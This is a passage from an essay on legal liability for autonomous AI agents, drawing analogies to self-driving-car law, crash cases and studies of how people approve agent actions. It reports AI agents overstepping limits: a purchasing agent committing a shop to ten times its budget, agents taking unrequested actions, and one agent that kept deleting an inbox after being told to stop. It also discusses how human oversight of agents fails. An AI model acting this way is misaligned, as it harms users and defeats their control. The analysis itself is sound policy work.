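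- **Duty of care.** Each party should take the care that its control allows. A user who can write the instructions, restrict the websites and approve each purchase has more to do than one who can only press "start". Developers of open-ended agents have to provide safeguards and explain what their agents can and cannot do.
- **Foreseeability.** A careful person guards only against harm that a reasonable person could anticipate. Interface accepts that agents are unpredictable, so some harm may be unforeseeable and hard to prevent through care. It also asks whether a user should have written a clearer instruction or the developer should have built an agent that copes with a vague one.
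- **Causation.** An injured person has to link the harm to somebody's lack of care. That is difficult when many companies contributed and nobody can explain the agent's behaviour. Interface would often hold everyone on the developers' side jointly responsible, so that the injured person does not have to choose among them.

In the companion paper *Position*, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues try to make foreseeability more concrete. They use existing technical research on autonomy, complexity and adaptability to list categories of harm that a developer or user ought to expect.

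Their approach seems right for the candle order, because overspending is an obvious risk with a purchasing agent, even if nobody predicted how this one would read the word "budget". *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, so an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. The paper applies this to organisations that deploy agents, so it counts against the shop owner as well as the provider. Causation is also simple, because a firm cap on everything the agent could commit the shop to would have prevented the loss.

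The purchasing agent's level is harder to determine. Restocking a shop is a fairly narrow function, which suggests a low level. But the agent decides how to do it and can reach any wholesaler on the web, which suggests Level 4 or higher. If the agent has a setting that requires the owner's approval for every order, and the owner switched it off, the level also depends on that choice.

### How far the scale follows the British Act

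Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a threshold. A vehicle either passes the self-driving test or fails it, and its self-driving feature is either on or off. Interface incorrectly describes the legislation as classifying vehicles by levels of autonomy. The gradual transfer of responsibility across five levels is therefore Interface's own idea.

The brief also uses the phrase "in charge" confusingly. It says that users are liable under the Act when they are in charge of the vehicle, and concludes that users in charge of an agent should be liable too. But under the Act, a *user-in-charge* is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, as Interface correctly explains elsewhere in the brief. The argument that liability should follow control does not depend on the phrase, but the Act supports it less than the brief suggests.

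Interface acknowledges other limits of the comparison. Cars pose an obvious risk to life and operate in a "somewhat bounded domain", and when the brief appeared there was almost no evidence of how well the Act worked. Nobody has a good way to measure an agent's level. Strict standards might discourage smaller companies from building agents, but they might also encourage safety research.

Two of the limits matter most. First, British cars need authorisation before they may drive themselves, whereas a user choosing an AI agent has no official assurance that it is safe and so has to choose more carefully. Second, if less control always meant less liability, users would have a reason to pick the most autonomous agent and ignore what it does. Interface therefore wants both provider and user to keep some responsibility. That seems fair in the candle case. The provider sold an agent that could commit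 a small shop to ten times its budget, and the owner gave it access to the shop's credit without setting a limit that the agent could not reinterpret.

### Scales that start from the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. They treat it as a choice that developers make separately from how capable the agent is. Their five levels take their names from what is left for the user to do, which in the gift shop would look like this:

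1. As an **operator**, the owner decides what to buy and where, and the agent helps when asked, for instance by comparing two prices.
2. As a **collaborator**, the owner shares the work with the agent and can take over any part of it.
3. As a **consultant**, the owner comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions but no longer does the buying.
4. As an **approver**, the owner hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for something important.
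5. As an **observer**, the owner can read a log of what the agent is doing and switch it off, but cannot otherwise influence it.

This scale is easier to apply than Interface's, because a court can find out what the owner was able to do. But it does not assign liability, and its fourth level depends on the agent's own judgement of what is important. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult. In the candle order, for example, an agent that believed it had spent nothing had no obvious reason to ask for permission.

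*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scale to sort companies' in-house agents by risk. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts it for regulated industries and separates an agent's autonomy from the range of things it can do. That distinction matters for liability because an agent that reads sales figures alone all night can do little damage if it cannot change records or place orders, while one that acts only twice a year may ruin the shop if it can sign contracts.

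Other writers borrow directly from the driving levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt them into a scale from no autonomy to full autonomy, and rate agents separately for their power to affect the world, the complexity of their goals and their generality. They do not think full autonomy is desirable unless an agent's effects are wholly contained. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) proposes six levels for agents that work with data, partly to clarify who is accountable. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares scales that measure an agent's performance, its role and its user's role. The same agent may be rated differently on each scale.

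*Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on robots and other AI systems with bodies, comes closest to the method of national driving laws. It recommends that policymakers define a responsible party similar to the authorised self-driving entity in the British Act.

No published proposal appears to use the Vienna Convention itself as the model. One reason may be that a legislature could copy the treaty's definition for AI agents but would have little use for its deeming clause. That clause, in Article 34bis, relaxes a rule that every vehicle must have a driver, and there is no general rule that every order, email or line of code must have a human author.

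### Which functions count as "all"

For a car, the list of functions is short and closed. Engineers could write it before anyone had built a self-driving car, because human drivers had been performing those functions for a century.

No such list exists for "restock the shop", so the provider's responsibility would depend on whether checking that the shop can sell what it buys counts as one of the functions. If it does, the agent did not perform all of them, and under the illustrative definition it was merely helping the owner, who remains the buyer. If it does not, the agent did the whole task and the provider may have to answer for it.

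A car can also fail to perform one of its functions, for instance by not detecting a cyclist. Because watching for cyclists is clearly part of driving, the system still counts as driving, but badly. With an AI agent, a court often cannot tell whether the agent did part of the task badly or was never supposed to do that part.

The list of functions grows as the agent adopts subgoals. To restock the shop more cheaply, an agent might open a trade account, write a program that watches prices, and email a wholesaler to ask for a discount, none of which the owner requested. Each of these adds functions, such as keeping the program secure or the email truthful. A coding agent's list is just as open-ended, because fixing a bug may require a new database, a different software library or a message to the customer who reported it.

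One solution is to write the list of acts in advance. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts the driving levels for companies' computer systems. At its supervised level, a system recommends acts from an "explicit, bounded catalog" and a human decides whether to carry them out. At higher levels, the system performs acts itself within set limits. A catalogue defines what "all" means, but it also removes much of the reason for using an agent, which is that an agent can find a way to do something its user had not thought of.

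### What would replace the design domain

*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains that a car's operational design domain can cover geography, time of day, weather and road features. The paper tries to write an equivalent for farm machines, so even moving a vehicle from the road to a field requires a new description.

For an agent, the natural equivalent is a set of permissions that specifies which accounts and websites it may use, how much it may spend, and whom it may contact. Tan calls the equivalent for self-rewriting systems a human-owned "envelope", with full authority for the AI inside it and none outside.

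Operating conditions are in one respect easier to enforce for an agent than for a car, because a bank can refuse every payment above €4,000, while nobody can control the weather a robotaxi drives in. But a limit on the shop's bank card would not have stopped the candle order, because the agent bought on credit. The owner needed a cap on everything the shop might owe, enforced by software that the agent could not override.

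An agent is much harder to contain if it can send messages or run code. If it has no access to a wholesaler's order page but can send email, it may write to the sales department and ask for 10,000 candles. If it can write and run programs, it can make itself new tools. Unlike a robotaxi, which cannot expand the district it drives in, an agent can sometimes expand what it is able to do without breaking any rule its owner thought to set.

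The other purpose of a design domain is to mark where the system must stop safely. A car at 100 km/h on a motorway cannot just switch itself off. Stopping is often easier for an agent, which can wait a day with little harm if it is unsure about an order. But once it has placed the order, only the wholesaler can undo it. The AAM/5C model treats a return to an earlier stable state as the equivalent of a car's safe stop, and at its highest level requires acts to be reversible. That works for code, which engineers can usually restore to an earlier version, but not for an email that somebody has already read. A useful domain for a general agent might therefore mainly be a list of the irreversible things it may do without asking.

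### Missing rules of conduct

Traffic law makes it fairly easy to decide whether a car drove badly. Under the British Act, the test is whether the car's behaviour would have been an offence if a human had been in control, and camera footage can often show this.

The same question does not help with the candles, because a human who orders 10,000 candles on credit commits no offence. The order was wrong only because the owner did not want it and could not afford it. Public rules cover some of what agents do, such as privacy and defamation rules for messages, fraud rules for payments, and copyright and unauthorised access rules for code. Most of these rules protect outsiders, and some depend on what a person knew or intended, which is hard to apply to software. They do not cover an agent that lawfully does a terrible job for its user.

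A court could instead ask what a competent person would have done. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on American agency law, the law on people who act for others. That law requires agents to act with the care, competence and diligence "normally exercised by agents in similar circumstances", taking into account any special skills they have. A human shop assistant who bought nearly seventeen years' supply of candles would plainly fail that test.

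The phrase "similar circumstances" is ambiguous because it could refer to human buyers or other AI agents. If most purchasing agents made the same mistake, the second reading would excuse it. *Operational Agency* (2026) warns more generally that AI's autonomy makes it hard to say what reasonable care requires and what was foreseeable. This is less of a problem for work people have long done, such as buying stock or keeping accounts, because courts can compare the agent with a careful human. It is a serious problem for work with no established practice, such as managing a hundred other agents overnight.

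Even an effective standard of care works slowly, because someone has to bring a claim and experts may disagree about what a careful buyer would have done. Regulators can count how often a robotaxi fleet runs red lights and suspend its permit if the number rises, but they could not easily count an AI agent's unreasonable purchases.

### Missing approval standards

Before an automated car may drive itself, somebody has to show that it is good enough. The Department for Transport's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework* deals separately with several stages of the British system: type approval, authorisation, operator licensing and checks on vehicles in use. Interface asks whether the most autonomous AI agents should also need authorisation for high-risk or open-ended uses.

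Agents do have technical standards, but of a different kind. Blycha and colleagues discuss the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol, which lets agents communicate with each other. Such standards, together with identity checks, can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anybody validly gave it authority. A car in the same position would have a number plate and a key but no approval and no registered keeper.

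Feng and colleagues propose an *autonomy certificate*, which is closer to approval. A developer would give a working agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit evaluator, along with an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent never acts above a certain level of autonomy. The body would run its own tests and issue a certificate for that level. Other developers and agents could read the certificate, which would apply only to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and environment. The developer would have to renew it if any of these changed.

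The shop owner could have used the certificate to choose an agent that always consults its user. But the certificate would show only how much an agent involves its user, not how well it buys, so a certified observer-level agent could still order 10,000 candles.

The proposed test also has a weakness, because it partly combines autonomy with capability, which the proposal is meant to separate. The evaluator first lets the agent try a set of tasks alone, then gives it more and more help until it succeeds, and uses the amount of help as a guide to its autonomy level. An agent that seldom asks for help but often fails could therefore get a low autonomy rating, although it is the kind that needs a warning.

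Frequent changes are another problem. A carmaker can test an update before sending it to the fleet, and roads change slowly. A purchasing agent's provider may replace the model several times a year, while wholesalers redesign their websites and users connect new tools at any time. Feng and colleagues suggest a quicker procedure for minor changes, but a new tool can transform an agent's abilities. If every new tool cancelled the certificate, few agents would stay certified for long.

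If no one approves a company's safeguards in advance, courts have to decide afterwards whether they were adequate. Blycha and colleagues point to a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. A judgment could give other companies some idea of what is expected of them, but it would come years after the events and cover only the facts of one case.

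### When autonomy changes during a task

A car can record when its driving system was switched on, so the law can treat the person in the driver's seat differently before and after that moment.

An agent may have no such switch. It might ask the shop owner whether to buy red or white candles, then choose a sixty-day credit agreement without asking. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2025) argues that this is typical. The agent's steps vary from one run to the next, its behaviour depends on earlier exchanges with the user, and the user's requests depend on what the agent has already produced, so it may be impossible to say whether a result came from the user, the agent or both.

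They also doubt that an agent has a fixed "intended use". In their example, an agent for drafting contracts gradually takes on financial forecasting and makes a serious error. The provider says nobody should have used it for forecasting, and the user replies that it had been forecasting successfully. If the definition depends on the delegated task, the parties may not agree on what the task was.

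Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the law may have to stop separating human from machine contributions and look at the outcome. That is persuasive for a research report that a person and an agent have rewritten together twenty times, but less so for purchases. An order is a single event with a time, a sum and a recipient, and a good log can show whether the owner approved it.

The definition could therefore apply to each consequential action instead of to the agent as a whole. For every order, payment or message, a court would ask whether a person or the agent chose it. This deals with most changes within a task, but not with early decisions that affect later ones. If the owner had approved "scented candles, best available price" without seeing the quantity, the log would show a human approval, although the agent had made every decision that mattered.

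### Whether narrow agents are different

A defender of the driving model can reply that these problems come from choosing too broad an example. The treaty defines only driving, which is one kind of transport, and legislators could likewise define payment, scheduling or customer-service agents and leave general-purpose agents for later.

The reply works well for an agent that makes payments. Such an agent has few functions: it identifies the payee, checks the amount and the available funds, sends the money and records the payment. Its domain is a set of accounts and a maximum sum, and software outside the agent can enforce both. Providers can test the agent on thousands of artificial invoices before it handles real money, and a payment to the wrong person is easy to recognise as an error. Mukherjee and Chang add that a company can foresee more of the harm its system may do if the system has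 a narrow purpose, which makes it fairer to hold the company responsible.

Scheduling seems equally simple to define as a closed list of functions, reading calendars and proposing times, but that list doesn't cover what the agent says when it has to explain its actions. If an agent moves a meeting and tells a client that the director is at a hospital appointment, it has disclosed private medical information, which no list of scheduling functions would mention. The same difficulty arises constantly in customer service, where a provider can limit refunds to €50 but cannot list in advance everything the agent might promise a customer.

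Customer service also shows that a definition is not always necessary. In a 2024 case that Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal did not need to know which functions the chatbot performed, because the airline had put it on its website to speak to customers. When a business uses a narrow agent to deal with the public, the business is usually the obvious party for a customer to pursue.

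Incentives are another difficulty. Kolt warns that if specialist agents have to meet a higher standard of care, well-resourced developers may decide not to build them. A law that made providers answer for payment agents but not for general ones would create the same incentive. A company could sell a "general assistant" that also makes payments, much as a carmaker can keep its system in the driver-assistance category by telling customers to watch the road.

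Legislators could prevent this by defining the function instead of the product. Any agent would then count as a payment system while it was making a payment, whatever else it could do, just as the treaty's definition applies to a car only while the system is driving. Banks could refuse payments from agents whose providers had not accepted responsibility for them. Defining the function is the most promising way to apply the driving model to AI agents, because it ties the definition to a bounded task even when the agent itself is general-purpose.

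It would still not have helped the shop owner. The agent made no payment, since the bill was not due for sixty days, and the eventual payment would have gone to the right company in the right amount. To cover the error, the law would have to define purchasing, which includes deciding what the shop needs. A narrow purchasing agent could do this if it reordered only products the shop already sold, from suppliers the owner had approved, up to a fixed total that included credit. The candle order would then have been impossible, or clearly the provider's fault. But such an agent could not look for a new supplier when the usual one had run out, and many owners would probably go back to a general agent.

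## Can a human supervisor be the one in control?

A legislator who cannot define an AI agent's task might instead treat the nearest human as the one in control. In a car, that is whoever sits in the driver's seat, and with an agent it is usually the user who clicks "Approve". If the purchasing agent had shown the gift shop's owner its order for 10,000 candles and the owner had approved it, this rule would make the order the owner's own act. No court would need to work out which decisions the agent had made.

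Saying that a human supervisor "could have" stopped an AI agent may mean that they had the authority to intervene or that they were able to. They have *formal authority* if a job description, a statute or a button on a screen permits them to intervene. They have *practical ability* only if an ordinary person in their position would notice the problem, understand it and act in time. Neither is the same as *actual intervention*, which is what they did. Article 8(5) of the Vienna Convention requires practical ability, since a driver must be able to control the vehicle. A rule that simply names the nearest human as the one in control is appealing because such a person nearly always exists and is easy to find, but it requires only formal authority.

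### How long a driver needs to take over

Researchers have measured practical ability more thoroughly in driving, or at least in driving simulators, than anywhere else. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. In each, a system drove while the participant had hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. Then a warning sounded or something happened on the road, and the experimenters timed how long the participant took to brake, steer or press a button.

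Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take back control, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 75 metres in that time. Averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it partly reflects how long they chose to wait.

Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to the time people took to take over. In the few experiments that tested it, a warning people could hear or feel saved 1.41 seconds compared with one they could only see. Participants were also a full second faster the second time they had to take over, but a motorist on a real road may get the first request after months of uneventful trips, with no such practice.

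These figures probably make human supervisors look better than they are. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that some people took much longer than average, and that crashes involve these outliers. The analysis also measured how quickly people took over, not how well, so someone who grabbed the wheel after two seconds and steered into the next lane would have counted as fast.

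Earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take over, and that ten is about enough. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, roughly matches this. If the occupant ignores a request to take over, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. A person can therefore be a reasonable fallback when the system can announce the handover well ahead, as at the end of a motorway section, but a poor one when a pedestrian steps into the road.

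### The safety driver in Tempe

In March 2018 a test car running Uber's driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had programmed the system to delay hard braking for one second in an emergency, in case of a false alarm. The system sounded a warning only 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

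Nobody could have responded to that warning, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for one. The board found that she had spent much of the trip looking at her phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also criticised Uber, which had cut its crews from two people to one, rarely checked whether operators were paying attention and did little about people's well-known tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails.

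Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

It is hard to call the conviction baseless, because Vasquez had formal authority, had practical ability at least when the shift began, and neglected the one thing she was there to do. But Uber designed the conditions in which she was likely to lose that ability. A law that applied only to the person who was supposed to be watching would not cover Uber's decision to put one person in the car instead of two.

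### The Benavides verdict

A civil jury can divide fault between a driver and a company. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its Autopilot driver assistance on. He bent down to look for the phone he had dropped, and the car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 100 km/h. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

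Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee would have been the driver under any reading of the Vienna Convention, had it applied. Tesla blamed him alone and pointed out that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the fault. Tesla owed about $243 million, made up of some $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

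The award was still under challenge in July 2026. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes a brief that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed in the federal appeals court on 9 July. They asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, arguing that excessive awards discourage innovation that benefits society. A Florida senator's bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems had stalled in committee in March.

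The jury accepted that McGee was in charge of the car and at fault, but still held Tesla partly responsible for how he came to stop watching. Even if the appeals court cuts the award, this reasoning supports examining a company's responsibility when a human has been named as supervisor.

### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a human can take the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The human who takes the blame similarly protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand in conditions the autopilot normally handled. Much of the public discussion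 focused on the pilots' mistakes.

A *liability sink* is the financial and legal counterpart. Lawton, Morgan, Porter and colleagues used the term in 2024 for doctors who work with AI recommendations. If a doctor accepts a wrong recommendation that harms a patient, the patient is likely to sue the doctor or the hospital, and they may be left with the costs because a case against the software company is so hard to prove. Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part, since her own inattention was serious. The shop owner who clicked "Approve" would fully be a liability sink.

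Legislators may not be able to rely on juries to correct for this. Awad and colleagues tested something similar in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. In some versions the human drove and the machine could override; in others the roles were reversed. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one. When the one driving made a mistake and the other failed to correct it, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

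People who read a short story about a crash do not hear weeks of evidence, and the Miami jury shows that real jurors sometimes hold a carmaker to account. Still, supervision produces exactly these cases of shared failure. A statute that named the nearest human as responsible would add a legal presumption to a bias people already seem to have. Awad and colleagues similarly concluded that leaving safety standards for such cars to juries may be too lenient on faulty technology.

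### Who was in control when the car crashed

Automated cars that hand over to a person need a rule for when responsibility passes to that person. Under the British Act, the user-in-charge's immunity lasts until the time allowed by a transition demand runs out, which works when the system issues the demand early enough. Beijing Business Today's *自动驾驶人机权责首次划定 保险产品设计破解新课题* (2026), an article on China's draft traffic law, raises a harder case, in which the system switches itself off in the last second before a crash and prompts the driver to take over.

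This problem has already occurred with driver assistance. In 2022 NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit stationary emergency vehicles, and found that, on average, Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact. The reason may be innocent, since engineers can reasonably program a system to disengage when it meets something it cannot handle. But if legal responsibility depended only on who was in control at the moment of impact, it would fall on the human every time.

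A liability rule could fix this by looking further back from the crash. NHTSA already requires companies to report certain crashes if the system was on at any point in the preceding 30 seconds. A liability rule could similarly keep the company answerable until the person has had a realistic amount of time to take over. Given the take-over studies, one second is plainly too short, and ten seconds is a sensible minimum for someone who was lawfully looking away. A driver who takes over voluntarily, for example to pass another car, could become answerable at once.

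Any such rule needs a reliable record of who was driving and when. Most new cars have an event data recorder, which stores speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash but may not show whether the person or the system was driving. Regulation No. 157 therefore requires a second device that records when the system switches on or off and when it issues a transition demand. German law also requires the car to store the time and place whenever control passes between person and system.

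A record can prove that a demand went out nine seconds before the crash, but not that the person understood it. It also helps only those who can read it. Industry sources told Beijing Business Today that carmakers alone hold the operating data and system logs, which leaves owners and insurers at a disadvantage in proving what happened. In the Benavides case, the plaintiffs' expert had to recover crash data from the car's computer after Tesla failed to produce it. Tesla denied hiding anything. A fair rule would give the injured person access to the record, and presume that the system was driving if the company cannot produce one.

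### What people do when an agent asks permission

The largest measurements of people supervising AI agents come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Until August 2026, the agent asked permission by default before running commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests. That figure alone proves little, since most of the commands were probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent showed them, which shows that they look closely when they have something substantial to judge.

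Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent among people who had already answered fifty or more requests. The company published these results to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in a low rate. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, but they knew they were being evaluated, which ought to have made them more careful than usual.

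People did better, though not well, in an independent experiment. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these overreaches. They received fewer approval requests than Anthropic's testers, and each request described the action in plain language, which may explain the difference.

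Yan's most useful result for lawyers comes from a second group, who first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. For 81 per cent of the rules they chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". When the agent asked to do something nobody had requested, they approved it two-thirds of the time. They had explicitly approved 90 per cent of the unrequested actions that went ahead. A court that relied on the log would find that the users had authorised nearly everything, and the users might well agree, since they reported a high sense of control.

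Expertise does not solve the problem. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, against 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70 per cent against 43). Wu and colleagues found that heavier use of agents did not explain this. The sample was not representative and the answers rely on memory, but few respondents would have had reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

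A person may also look at the work and still miss the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes code that failed a visible check, and sometimes faulty code that passed every visible check. Participants easily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent ones while remaining highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not have revealed the fault. In earlier interviews, one user described scrolling through YouTube while the agent worked, which is similar to what happened in Tempe.

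It is therefore risky to treat a long run of approvals as evidence of what somebody wanted. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference.

### Interrupting instead of approving

People may still be supervising an agent even if they rarely refuse its actions. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Approving each action is only a small part of this oversight, and perhaps the least effective.

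Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of the agent's turns (continuous stretches of work), compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, though an interruption shows only that the user noticed something. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical details or corrections, and sometimes because the agent was slow.

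Most unattended runs were short when Anthropic collected these data in late 2025 and early 2026. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand exceeded roughly 45 minutes. Other companies' agents also seem to have run unattended only briefly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, of which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened.

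Anthropic estimated that when customers build their own agents on its models, a person has some involvement in 87 per cent of the actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent of the actions on the most complex tasks.

Human approval is also becoming less common. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off. Since 14 August, new sessions on most of Anthropic's paid plans for individuals and teams have by default used an automated check that allows actions it classes as safe and blocks risky ones. If the check works as well as Anthropic reports, this may be much safer. But it leaves little basis for applying the nearest-human rule, because no human has approved most of the actions.

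### When a human should count as in control

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that the responsibilities of a role should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and free of conflict with their other duties. Their example of an unrealistic demand is expecting a person to take over an automated vehicle instantly. A fair rule would turn these requirements into conditions that a court can check, and the evidence suggests four such conditions.

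The first condition is notice. The person must know that they are supervising, and must get a signal they will perceive when the system needs a decision. A warning 0.2 seconds before impact is too late to count as notice, and a request that looks the same as the fifty before it is too easy to miss. An agent's provider could meet this condition by asking rarely and making the important requests look different.

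Agents can meet the time condition more easily than cars, because an order for candles can usually wait until the next morning. The difficulty is the number of actions a supervisor has to review. In Yan's experiment, participants who had to decide on every action spent about eight seconds on each, which is enough for a lounge pass but not for a supply contract. If an employer gives one person a hundred agents to watch, that person loses the extra time, even though each action could have waited.

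Approval of agent actions most often falls short because the person approving has too little information. The screen would have to show the shop owner that the order was for 10,000 candles, that the shop would owe €40,000 and that the wholesaler would not take them back, not just "Scented candles, best available price". Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners understand an agent mainly through what they can see and review. They recommend making the consequences of an action, and whether anyone can reverse it, much clearer. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets.

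Finally, the means of stopping the agent must work. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to, even though she had full formal authority over it. An instruction typed into a conversation is an unreliable way to stop an agent because the agent has to process it correctly. Software outside the agent can instead cut off its access to the mailbox.

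If the provider met all four conditions and the owner still approved the order, the owner should answer for it. If any condition was not met, the approval should count as some evidence of what the owner wanted but should not shift responsibility from the provider. The provider should have to prove that it met the conditions, since it designed the screen and holds the logs. It could do so partly by experiment, using Anthropic's method of slipping a dangerous command into an ordinary session, which measures users' practical ability quite directly. A provider whose users caught only one such command in seven could hardly claim that they were in control.

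Supervisors would keep their own duties under this rule. A supervisor who is paid to watch the road but looks at a phone instead has done wrong, whatever the system does, and should answer for that neglect. The company should answer for the quality of the driving and for how it organised the supervision.

### The case for making users share the burden

Many people who run agents unsupervised do so knowingly. By Anthropic's count, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some time switched permission requests off or told the agent not to ask again about commands. They gained speed, and the provider could not see what they stood to lose on their computers. If the provider had to pay for every loss that followed, careful users would subsidise careless ones through the price, and users would have little reason to keep a backup or set a spending limit. The provider might also bring back the constant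 permission requests that people have learned to ignore.

This is a good argument about users' own losses. A developer who turns off every safeguard and loses a week of work has little to complain about if the company described the risk honestly. The argument is weaker when the safeguards were off by default, because keeping a default is not much of a choice. Users also don't accept every risk by accepting one, so a user who knows an agent may delete the wrong file has not thereby agreed that it may email a customer list to a stranger.

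The argument does not work against outsiders. Herzberg had not agreed to test Uber's software, and the customers on that list have not agreed to anything. Outsiders should be able to claim in full from whichever party the law makes answerable, without first proving who was supervising whom. The user and provider can then divide the cost between them, much as the Miami jury divided the fault between McGee and Tesla. A user who switched off a working safeguard would pay more, and one who clicked "Approve" on an uninformative request would pay little or nothing.

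## When an AI agent has no single operator

Dividing a loss between one user and one provider is manageable when both are easy to find. But many agents involve several companies, and some run for a person nobody can identify.

Responsibility is easier to assign for a car because a car is one object. Dozens of suppliers make its cameras, brakes and chips, but one company assembles them, someone approves or certifies the whole car, and a register links its number plate to a keeper. An AI agent is assembled only when somebody uses it. Its behaviour depends on the model, the provider's standing instructions, the user's goal, the tools it can call and whatever text it reads while working. Nobody approves that combination, and it may never occur again.

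### One airline, one chatbot

The dispute over Air Canada's chatbot was an easy case because a single company had offered the chatbot to the public. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned Jake Moffatt, a passenger whose grandmother had died. The chatbot told him that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back for $1,630.36, applied in time and got no refund.

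Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

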